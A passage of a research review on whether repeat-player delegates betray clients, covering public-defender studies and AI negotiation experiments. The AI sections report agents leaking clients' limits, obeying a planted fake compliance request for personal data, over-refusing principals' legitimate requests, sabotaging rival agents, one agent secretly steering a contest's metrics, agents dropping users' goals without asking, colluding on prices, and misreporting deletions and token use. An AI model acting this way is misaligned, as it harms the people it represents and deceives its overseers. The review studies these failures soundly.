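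This distortion should also make familiar prosecutors and judges look more inclined to go to trial, so their higher odds of a plea are the more surprising finding. That effect became too small to distinguish from chance in the weighted analysis, but one interview makes it plausible. The prosecutor said that some judges were his friends, and that he spoke to them when they upset negotiations. He complained about defendants who refused his offer and pleaded guilty without a deal. He might recommend 30 years and the defender probation, and the judge would then give eight years. "Why would you negotiate with us ever", he asked, if the judge offered something better? If the judge agrees to stop giving these lower sentences, defendants must either accept the prosecutor's offer or go to trial, however loyal their lawyer is.

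Metcalfe did not compare sentences, so the extra trials could mean that familiar defenders fought harder or that they received worse offers. Haynes, Ruback and Cusick (2010) studied sentences in Pennsylvania between 1990 and 2000, asking whether they varied with how alike the members of a workgroup were, how closely they worked and how stable the group was. As Metcalfe summarises their results, judges were less likely to impose prison or jail in counties where more of them shared the district attorney's sex, age group or political party. Incarceration was more likely where judges and the district attorney had attended college in the state. Most of the workgroups were stable, so there was too little variation to learn much about the effect of stability. The similarity measures also compared all of a county's judges with its elected district attorney, so they leave out the defence lawyer and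 the prosecutor who handled the case.

### Every fifth murder defendant

Records like these can't show what difference a lawyer made for a client, because lawyers and cases aren't matched at random. Defendants with money hire the lawyers they want, judges may give hard cases to lawyers they trust, and a defendant who expects to lose may decide that a private lawyer isn't worth the cost. If the kind of lawyer is assigned at random, the two groups of defendants should be alike in everything else, including what the files don't record.

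Philadelphia has come close to running this experiment. Since April 1993, a court clerk has logged murder defendants who can't afford a lawyer and sent every fifth one to the Defender Association, a nonprofit that employs the public defenders. Judges appoint private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) followed 3,157 of these defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

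| | Sent to public defenders | Sent to appointed lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Had a public defender by formal arraignment | 59.2% | 15.5% |
| Guilty of at least one charge | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Pleaded guilty | 38.4% | 28.1% |
| Life sentence | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Expected time in prison | 9.8 years | 11.0 years |

Many defendants changed lawyers after the clerk's decision. Some hired their own, and public defenders had to give up cases in which they had represented a witness or another defendant. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would lose the benefit of random assignment, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by whose turn it was in the clerk's log. Defendants who came up on the public defenders' turn were 43.7 percentage points more likely to have a public defender and 6.7 points less likely to get a life sentence. Dividing 6.7 by 0.437, an instrumental variable method, gives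 an estimate that actually having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points.

After adjusting for differences such as age and criminal record, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent, or 2.6 years. They also estimated a 19 per cent fall in murder convictions, but this result is less certain. Without the adjustments, the effect is about half as large and could be due to chance. When they instead compared clients by the lawyer who ended up representing them, as most earlier researchers had, the estimated reduction in prison time fell from 2.6 years to 0.7.

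Public defenders' clients were also about 76 per cent more likely to plead guilty than clients of appointed lawyers. They were just as likely to be convicted of something, but they spent less time in prison. Anderson and Heaton interpret this as a sign that public defenders persuaded clients to admit to lesser charges, while appointed lawyers took more cases to trial and lost. A high rate of guilty pleas is therefore poor evidence that defenders are giving in to prosecutors at their clients' expense.

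Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* found a similar result in San Francisco by comparing people accused in the same case. One defender's office usually can't represent them all, so some get a public defender and others an appointed private lawyer, while the prosecution and the evidence stay largely the same. Public defenders cut the chance of a prison sentence by 22 per cent and the length of prison sentences by 10 per cent. The 22 per cent is a fall of only 1.8 percentage points, since few of these defendants went to prison. California Policy Lab's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* adds that public defenders' clients were 6 per cent less likely to be convicted, and that the differences were larger in serious cases.

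### Pay, help and dependence on judges

The Philadelphia public defenders belonged to a unit of about ten lawyers who must have met the same homicide prosecutors repeatedly. If such familiarity usually led lawyers to sell out their clients, these clients should have done badly. But the public defenders differed from appointed lawyers in much more than familiarity with prosecutors. They worked in pairs on each murder case, with investigators and with specialists who looked into the client's past for reasons to reduce the sentence. They earned salaries and could hire experts from their own budget, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money.

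For most of the period, an appointed lawyer received $1,333 if a case ended before trial. A trial paid $2,000, which covered the first half-day in court, and then $400 for each full day, with nothing extra for more preparation. Several of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed said that this led appointed lawyers to prepare little and go to trial often. One appointed lawyer said he thought time with the client was "highly overrated", though persuading a frightened young client to accept a plea can take many hours.

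The appointed lawyers were often repeat players too. Shortly before the public defenders began taking murder cases, one private lawyer received 62 homicide appointments in two years. These lawyers depended on judges for their next case, and the judges had reasons to prefer lawyers who kept the docket moving and asked for few experts. One lawyer thought the courts kept appointing the same people because they made no trouble and prepared little, which is close to what Blumberg described. At least one other appointed lawyer denied being influenced by such considerations, and most interviewees said that political favouritism in appointments had declined. Still, if any long relationship harmed clients in Philadelphia, it is more likely to have been the one with the judges than the one with the prosecutors.

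To isolate the effect of pay, *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) compares court-appointed and paying clients of the same lawyer. It uses 64,209 felony charges from Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio. Two thirds of the lawyers there had both kinds of client in the same year. Appointed clients were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted, and about 8 points of this gap remained among similar cases handled by the same lawyer in the same year. A lawyer knows the same prosecutors whoever is paying her, so familiarity can't explain the remaining gap.

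The fee schedule may be one reason. An appointed lawyer received a flat $500 for a guilty plea in a minor felony, equal to two and a half hours at the usual private rate of $200 an hour. Before mid-2009, a lawyer who didn't settle could claim only about $75 an hour, and a judge could cut her bill. Appointed cases closed 13 per cent faster than privately paid ones, and lawyers in a 2010 survey said they spent fewer hours on them and filed fewer motions. After the county began offering a flat fee for dismissals as well, clients' results improved slightly, though Agan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Defendants also weren't randomly divided into those who could pay and those who couldn't. Agan and colleagues tested for hidden differences between the two groups and concluded that these probably mattered little, but defendants with money may have advantages that don't appear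 in the case files.

Other evidence also suggests that lawyers' pay affects case outcomes. After a statewide cut in appointed lawyers' hourly rate, dismissals became 5.5 per cent less likely and incarceration 6.5 per cent more likely, according to a 2024 study by Landon cited in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026). Flat fees are not the whole problem. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of the federal courts by the economist Radha Iyengar, in which public defenders won sentences 16 per cent shorter than those won by appointed lawyers paid by the hour.

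All of this fits one-sided disloyalty better than collusion, since a lawyer whose fee has run out can stop working without coordinating with the prosecutor.

### Years in the courthouse

Mikdash and colleagues compared lawyers working under the same pay system in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. A rotating list there gives each poor defendant facing a misdemeanour charge the next eligible lawyer. Using 20,895 charges from 2013 to 2022, they estimated how good each of 180 lawyers was at getting charges dismissed. Having a lawyer near the top of the ranking rather than one near the bottom raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The average chance was 53 per cent.

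Experience is a rough stand-in for familiarity, because lawyers get to know more prosecutors the longer they work in a courthouse. In Travis County the better lawyers had less experience. But experience, race and law school together explained only 8 per cent of the differences between lawyers, and successful lawyers may stop taking appointed misdemeanours as their private practices grow. Anderson and Heaton describe a study by Abrams and Yoon that found the opposite among public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, whose office assigned cases at random. Each extra year of experience shortened sentences by 1.7 per cent. If years of contact with prosecutors do weaken a defender's loyalty to her clients, the skill she gains seems to make up for it, at least when she is paid a salary.

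### Following the client or staying in the courtroom

Some offices assign defenders to a courtroom or to one stage of a case, so a client gets a new lawyer at each hearing while the lawyer sees the same judge and prosecutors all week. One critic compared a defender's relationship with her regular judge to a marriage. The American Bar Association recommends that one lawyer represent the client throughout the case.

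In 2015–16 the Defender Association of Philadelphia moved part of the way towards this for its less serious felony cases. If a court postponed a trial, the client now kept the same lawyer. Because the change came in stages, *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) could compare cases under the old and new systems while the office and its salaried staff stayed the same. It found no evidence that clients under the new system were less likely to be convicted or spent less time behind bars.

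Of the assignment studies, this one comes closest to testing courtroom closeness. If lawyers had been sacrificing clients to keep the courtroom regulars happy, tying lawyers more closely to their clients should have helped the clients. However, the change was small, and its effects may have cancelled out. Abrams and Goonetilleke point out that lawyers who stay in one courtroom build stronger relationships with its judges and prosecutors and may get better deals.

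Heavy caseloads may also have hidden any benefit of continuity, since keeping the same client helps little if the lawyer has no time for him. The average American public defender took on 370 cases in 2007. The same organisation's homicide lawyers each took on roughly a dozen new murder cases a year, judging from Anderson and Heaton's figures. Their success shows what well-supported repeat players can do, but it is weaker evidence about a defender with 15 cases that day. None of these studies varied caseload alone, so its effect is harder to isolate than that of pay.

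### What is left of the workgroup account

The case records fit Eisenstein and Jacob's description of people who share an interest in settling well. Nearly all felony cases in Metcalfe's county ended in pleas, whether or not the lawyers had met before, and in Philadelphia the lawyers who arranged more pleas served their clients better. The records also give some support to Blumberg's suspicion of lawyers who need the court's goodwill to earn a living. They contain no good evidence that a defender's closeness to prosecutors leads to more prison time for her clients.

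Studies with random or near-random assignment can't rule out collusion between familiar prosecutors and defenders, because they compare types of lawyer. None compares how the same defender does against prosecutors she knows and against strangers. The studies also mostly report averages, which would hide a defender who trades one client's interests for another's. Mikdash and colleagues found that lawyers who were especially good at winning dismissals for Black clients were hardly better than average for white ones, so a lawyer's average can conceal large differences between clients. Nothing in their data suggests that the lawyers were trading one group's interests for the other's, and estimates for single lawyers are noisy.

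Randomly pairing defenders with prosecutors would allow a proper test of whether familiarity between them affects clients' outcomes. The public defender Metcalfe interviewed said her office had once paired her with a single prosecutor and had recently decided to randomise the pairings. If other offices do the same and keep complete records, researchers could compare each client's outcome with how often the two lawyers had met.

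Barton and Neligh (2026), in *Mixed Repeated and One Time Player Games*, registered an experiment in July 2026 in which students will play prosecutors, public defenders and defendants for money. The same lawyers meet repeatedly, while each defendant takes part in only one case. A fair trial is equally likely to end in conviction or acquittal, so if defendants receive more than half of the full penalty on average, the lawyers' relationship may be harming them. The experiment is due to run until May 2027, with ten sessions and about 200 observations, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

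## Experiments with AI agents that act for different people

Researchers can easily repeat a negotiation between AI delegates and change only the agent, its instructions or its counterpart, whereas they can seldom rerun a court case with a different lawyer. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. Their agents often got less for their principals than they could have, usually without coordinating with the other side's agent. In a few experiments, agents with conflicting orders did coordinate, mostly to end a conflict or to overcharge outsiders.

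### The same bicycle at two prices

In Project Deal, the office market where Claude agents did all the trading, Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. Each of the 69 volunteers told Claude in a short interview what they would buy or sell, at what price, and how they wanted it to bargain, and could not intervene after that. Only one market was real, and its 186 deals determined who took home which items. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

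Anthropic then compared the same people and the same items across the markets to estimate what the stronger agent was worth.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher, but possibly by chance |
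| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, but possibly by chance |

The average price was about $20, so each price difference is 12 or 13 per cent of the average. On these estimates, an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5 more for an item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

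The volunteers hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't clearly help. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews.

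Haiku's users lost money, but this doesn't show that Haiku was disloyal, because it may have been worse at haggling. Anthropic reports no sign that agents on opposite sides coordinated, and no agent took a share of the price. The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes both models, and trades between colleagues for small sums may not involve much hard bargaining. Opus may also have found better trading partners, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at haggling.

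Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found similar gaps among older models. They had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and was told to get the lowest price it could. The seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost. Some buyers' agents spent more than the budget and some sellers' agents accepted less than cost, though their instructions forbade both. The choice of seller's agent mattered more than the choice of buyer's agent. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying.

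Buyers' agents with large budgets also gave in sooner and won smaller discounts. An agent told to pay as little as possible shouldn't bargain less hard because its user has more money, so this looks like one-sided disloyalty from habit. Part of the difference in discounts may come from the budget limit itself. An agent with $800 needs a discount of at least 20 per cent to buy a $1,000 television, while an agent with $1,200 can also buy at full price. Completed purchases on small budgets will therefore show bigger discounts even if both agents bargain equally well. A small budget is also a good excuse for refusing an offer, and sellers may respond to it.

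Other losses came from what the agents didn't know. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent tried to predict the ranking. The agents put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

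Anthropic found that its markets fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because they traded badly. The loss test compares an agent with a loyal delegate, who would have made many of the same mistakes after the same five-minute chat. Anthropic also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

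### Measuring agents against the best possible deal

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores agents on how much of the available value they secure for a user when they schedule meetings or haggle in a marketplace. This shows how far agents fall short, which comparing two agents with each other does not. Leading models usually completed the task but often secured less value than they could have. A separate score covers how carefully the agent worked, which is useful because a careless agent can get a good price by luck.

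Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared AI agents with the perfectly rational players of economic theory. In their game, a buyer knows how strong demand for a product will be and a seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a contract that fixes a quantity and a payment. Economists have worked out how perfectly rational players would bargain in this game, including how quickly they would agree. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play it in 9,840 negotiations, always against another AI agent.

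The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the most that buyer and seller could have earned together. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, when rational players would have needed 1.25. If a $100 deal loses a tenth of its value with each round after the first, two companies that agree in the third round have only $81 to share. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the value. Real agents can exchange three offers in a minute, so they would usually lose much less to delay. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

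Loss-making contracts were a more serious problem. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest group in none. Signing such a contract fails the loss test on any view, since a loyal delegate would have walked away. Agents can make this mistake without coordinating, and a simple check of the profit before signing would prevent it.

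How the two sides split the money depended a good deal on which company made the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' best models. A seller who chose it would lose money because of how it bargains, however capable it was at other tasks.

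The strongest influence on the split was patience, meaning how much the instructions made each side lose from delay. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment produced. Anthropic found that instructions matter little, but those instructions concerned manner, such as "negotiate hard", whereas patience in this game was a number that both agents knew. In theory, a side that loses less by waiting gets better terms. Conversation also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while for some of Google's models the change helped the seller.

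### What one careless sentence costs

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much clients lose when their agents reveal too much. In this benchmark, agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, sales and similar matters for a client who sets a limit, such as the least she will accept. The counterpart is a program that follows fixed rules. If the agent reveals the client's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and won't change its offer. Liu scored each deal from 0, for a deal at the limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. Deals worse than the limit scored less than 0.

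In one test, a client wanted a credit from her internet provider and would take no less than $145. The company offered $140. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the state unless they agreed on at least $145, and the client got $145.

Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that shared useful evidence, asked its client before taking risky steps and never revealed the client's limit. Its deals scored 0.70 on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, with no other change, the score fell to 0. Forcing the same disclosure on two language models cut their scores by about 0.3. That figure includes only cases where the model reached a deal both with and without the forced disclosure and had not already revealed the limit itself. These are worst-case losses, because the counterpart is deliberately ruthless. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit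 a limit they have learned.

Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against duties taken from American agency law. The agent had to stay within the client's limit, act only with her permission and keep her confidences. The best model reached the right outcome without a breach in 75 per cent of cases and the weakest in 6 per cent. The rule-based agent did so in 92 per cent, though Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark builds its cases.

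In 48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, the agent broke at least one duty. Some breaches cost the client nothing, as when an agent accepted a good offer without the required approval. But 71 per cent of the agreements with a breach left the client with no more than her minimum. All but one of the models revealed this minimum more often than they accepted less than it. An agent can therefore obey its instructions about price and still give away everything the client might have gained above her minimum.

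In some cases, Liu also planted an instruction in the counterpart's message, such as a fake compliance check asking for the client's passport number and home address. The models obeyed in 5 to 57 per cent of these cases. They gained nothing by obeying, and the counterpart needed no understanding with them, so by the report's tests this is one-sided disloyalty that an opponent exploits.

### Agents that leak and agents that refuse

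PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi released in June 2026, covers six kinds of failure. It penalises refusals as well as leaks, because an agent that refused to discuss anything would protect every secret but be useless.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact the principal told it to withhold |
| Capitulation | Drops the principal's position under pressure |
| Posture | Hints that the principal is eager or rushed, without stating a fact |
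| Authoring | Writes the secret into an email, listing or other document |
| Moderation | Betrays a third party's confidence, such as the name of a witness |
| Over-refusal | Turns down the principal's own reasonable request |

Li and Shi tested 13 models in 36 situations, each with three sets of instructions, and ran the whole test five times. Other language models played the counterparts and judged whether the agent had harmed its principal. Nine of the models harmed their principals in at most 19.5 per cent of cases. GLM-4.6 did so in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 53.6 per cent, GPT-5 in 71.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3 per cent.

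The three worst models failed to do what the principal legitimately asked in 67 per cent of their conversations and leaked in only 3 per cent. For the nine better models, the figures were 14 and 12 per cent. A principal with one of the three worst models would lose mainly because it wouldn't help her, for example by refusing to summarise her own notes. On these numbers, most people would do better with an agent that leaks somewhat more often but does what they legitimately ask, though someone with one very damaging secret might choose differently.

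Li and Shi tried to improve the agents with seven written rules. One rule was to treat the counterpart as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify, and another was to decline a question without revealing what the agent was protecting. The rules cut harm from 25 to 12 per cent for Qwen3-32B but raised it from 44 to 76 per cent for GPT-5-mini. They also led agents to mistake their own principal for the counterpart. In a separate check, agents with the rules wrongly refused their principal in nine of 12 cases. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to three.

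Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate a more loyal one. The best resulting model leaked less and refused less than the model they had started from, but none of five further experiments lowered both rates again. They conclude that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is a structural limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from small models and a modest amount of training.

There is some outside support for this. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, training an earlier model in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Liu also tried the seven rules on Qwen3.5-9B and found fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

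Li's employer, Pine AI, sells negotiating agents, so it benefits if customers believe that ordinary models can't be trusted to represent them. That is a reason to be cautious about how PrincipalBench defines harm, although Liu, at Stanford, found plenty of leaks with a different test. The choice of judge also matters, because GPT-5-mini was both the main judge of harm and one of the worst performers. It agreed with two other judges on all 60 conversations in a clear-cut set, but on the borderline answers of a small trained model, it and a second judge agreed barely more often than chance.

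PrincipalBench counts a leak as harm even if the counterpart never uses the information, so it measures the risk of loss better than actual loss. None of the six failures requires two delegates to work together, and the agents gained nothing from any of them.

### Three agents with one program to rewrite

Delegates can't collude unless they can adjust to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could adjust. Three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to rewrite a shared program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, so at most one could succeed. The agents didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

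All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended, but the newer Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable in the study, usually settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't being hostile. They then repaired the damage, explained the problem in written notes and asked for a human to step in.

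A truce of this kind involves coordination, but it is hard to see what the people the agents act for lose by it. A loyal contractor who found two others rebuilding the same kitchen to different plans would also stop and call the owner. The agents gained only an end to the conflict. In some Mythos episodes, one agent first won by force, then later gave up its advantage and agreed to a truce.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measurements that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

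The agents coordinated explicitly, and two of the three users got none of what they had asked for. But the tasks were incompatible, so at least two users would have been disappointed however loyal their agents were. Suppose that continued fighting would give each user a one in five chance of getting the program in her language, and leave a two in five chance that nobody gets a working program. A fair contest would give each user a one in three chance and always produce a working program, so all three users would have chosen it beforehand. An agent that concedes after losing such a contest is therefore keeping an agreement that was good for its user when it was made.

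This is a good argument that conceding is not disloyal in itself, but a weaker defence of what these agents did. If the Rust agent shaped the rules, the other two users never had a one in three chance, and their agents should have noticed. The agents could also have asked before conceding. A user may want the program in Go because everyone on her team knows Go, in which case the Rust version's speed makes no difference to her. Under the duties that Liu tested, giving up a client's whole objective without asking her would be a breach of authority even if it turned out well. Whether it was also a loss depends on what the users would have agreed to, and here the orders came from researchers, so there were no real users to ask.

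All three agents were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier. Anthropic found that copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one run, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. But similarity doesn't always help copies cooperate. When copies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which hurt them all. Agents from different companies might find it harder to make a truce or to collude, but this experiment didn't include any.

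### Sellers who agreed on a price

Anthropic's agents colluded most readily when they were selling. In the same study's pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

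Suppose five sellers pay $10 per item and 100 customers each want one. If the sellers compete, the price falls to little more than $10 and they earn almost nothing. If they all hold the price at $15, each sells 20 items and makes a $100 profit, and the customers together pay nearly $500 more.

The agents fixed prices to benefit the sellers they worked for, and only the customers lost. But an agreement on minimum prices can be illegal, and an agent that exposes its owner to prosecution serves her badly.

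The pricing game is relevant to collusion against principals in one respect. It shows that agents can coordinate through public information alone, so a principal could read every message between two agents and still miss the coordination.

### Agents that meet again

Economists and lawyers first became suspicious of human delegates because of their repeated dealings. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether AI agents learn from such dealings. Five agents represented parties such as a company, a ministry and local communities, and negotiated a series of projects. Each project raised five issues with four options each, and a proposal passed if four of the five parties accepted it. One agent had secret orders to prevent any agreement while appearing to bargain in good faith. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted each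 of the others, and they could carry only these scores into the next negotiation.

Sarker and colleagues compared agents that kept trust scores with agents that kept none, which is close to comparing acquaintances with strangers. The agents identified the saboteur within a few projects, but this alone did not reliably lead to more agreements. Trust scores raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the researchers also told the agents how to use them.

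A separate test by Anthropic suggests that newer models are better at learning whom to distrust. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time even when that scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

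Reaching more agreements doesn't always help the principals. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini agents without step-by-step reasoning agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, but about two thirds of those deals were invalid because a party had accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning, about one deal in seven was invalid. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached nearly as many agreements, and almost none were invalid. The loss test easily detects these bad deals, but they seem to have happened because the agents were too ready to agree. There is no sign that the agents arranged them together or gained from them.

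Every party in this experiment kept the same agent throughout, so an agent that gave way on one project might have been loyally earning goodwill that its own principal could use on the next. The agents in Project Deal also traded with each other for as long as the market lasted, and each served one person. The worry about brokers and defence lawyers is that they sacrifice a client's interests to earn goodwill that will benefit only themselves or a later client. Testing for that requires keeping the same agents while changing their principals, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

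The other tests can't replace it either. The counterpart in Liu's test is a fixed program that can't remember or return a favour, so the results would be the same whether or not the models were inclined to trade favours. The absence of collusion in such a benchmark is due to its design and is not evidence about the agents.

An experiment to detect such collusion would not be hard to build. A researcher could have two agents remember their past dealings with each other and each represent a new client in every case, while other pairs of agents handle the same cases as strangers. Scoring each deal against the best a faithful agent could reach, as Liu does, would then show what each client lost. The researcher would need to look at individual clients as well as averages, because agents that traded one client's interests for another's, like the public defender with two burglary clients, could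 leave the average almost unchanged.

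## Which human mechanisms carry over to AI delegates

No one has yet tested AI delegates that keep meeting while their clients change, so the human cases remain the best guide to how such delegates might behave. They are a good guide only where AI delegates work under the conditions that led human agents to act against their clients' interests. Seven mechanisms recur in the evidence on brokers and lawyers, and each depends on some feature of the delegate's position, such as its pay, memory or workload.

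### A thin stake in the outcome

A broker who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price gains little from a better offer but bears the expense of waiting for one. Economists still disagree about how much home sellers lose as a result. There is strong evidence that pay changes what human delegates do, since the same Texas lawyers got better results for paying clients than for clients they were appointed to represent.

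An AI agent earns no money and has no free time to protect. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that its failures often come from a lack of competence, so paying it by results would address the wrong problem. Kolt also warns against programming agents to care about their own money, because that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control.

The company that runs the agent does have an income, however. Pine AI, the bill-negotiating company that employs Li, takes 20 to 30 per cent of confirmed savings from customers on its monthly plan, according to Pine's *Pricing & Billing FAQ*. Customers on the annual plan spend credits and pay no percentage. If a second phone call would save a monthly customer another $40 and cost Pine $3, its fee would be about $10, so the call would be worth making. On the annual plan, Pine would get no share of the saving. If customers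 with the same kind of bill saved more on the monthly plan, the fee might be the reason. But customers choose their own plans, so Pine would have to assign plans at random to be sure.

Intercom earns money from its customer-service agent, Fin, when Fin closes a case. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge of 99 cents per resolution, due only when the customer confirms that Fin's answer solved the problem. Fin acts for the business that deploys it, so the customer is its counterpart. If a business let Fin issue refunds, Intercom would earn the same 99 cents whether Fin explained the refund policy or gave away $50. The flat fee that Texas paid for a guilty plea had a similar flaw. However, a business that noticed the giveaways would cancel. The price can also influence Fin only if Intercom trains or instructs it with resolutions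 in mind.

Payments from sellers come closest to a broker's commission. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and for $450 but buys the $450 one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller, and she never learns about the cheaper offer.

Models will promote a sponsor's products against users' interests if instructed to. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 study of sponsored recommendations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted predatory sponsored products in all 200 trials, and ten open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. When users asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about 20 words, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 for the open-source models and to zero for OpenAI's. These results don't show that companies give models such instructions. *Generative AI Advertising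 as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that the advertising officially documented in major assistants by May 2026 was mostly clearly labelled sponsored units. It found no public record of a system that auctions places inside the generated answer.

Training could also have the same effect as a commission if it rewards agents for reaching agreement. A researcher could test this by rewarding one copy of a model for the number of deals it closes and another for the value its client receives, then giving both the same cases. If the first copy closed more deals on worse terms for its clients, the reward would be working much like a broker's commission.

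### An information advantage over the client

Volunteers in Project Deal hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. Clients of brokers and lawyers often fail to notice poor representation too, and their ignorance hurts them when the delegate also has a reason to exploit it. AI users can easily be just as ignorant. Kolt points out that they know little about an agent's abilities beforehand and may be unable to judge its work afterwards.

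An agent's own account of its work may not help much. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names that were still in its working context. The paper also cites tests in which the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, on one run of a coding task as on another. Models also underestimated their own usage. A user who pays by the token would struggle to tell a thorough negotiation from a padded one.

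An AI user can check her delegate far more easily than a home seller can check a broker. She can ask another company's model for a price, or run the same negotiation many times against a simulated opponent. Chicago agents had the smallest advantage over sellers on streets where sellers could learn from their neighbours' sales, so checking might protect AI users too. But 70 per cent of home sellers spoke to only one agent before hiring, and most AI users probably won't check either.

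A researcher could distinguish exploitation from incompetence by telling the agent, in a randomly chosen half of cases, that its user will compare the result with an independent estimate. If results were better in those cases, the agent could have done better in the others too; otherwise, lack of skill would be the likelier explanation.

### Reputation with the counterpart

CarEdge sells an AI agent that haggles with car dealers by email and text. According to Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025), consumers buy a car every three to five years, while the agent negotiates constantly and has collected prices from thousands of dealerships. The agent is therefore a repeat player with one-shot clients, like a lawyer who specializes in car-accident claims. CarEdge says the agent has been used over 10,000 times and saves buyers more than $1,000 on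 average. A buyer can't tell from that average whether the agent could have saved them $1,500.

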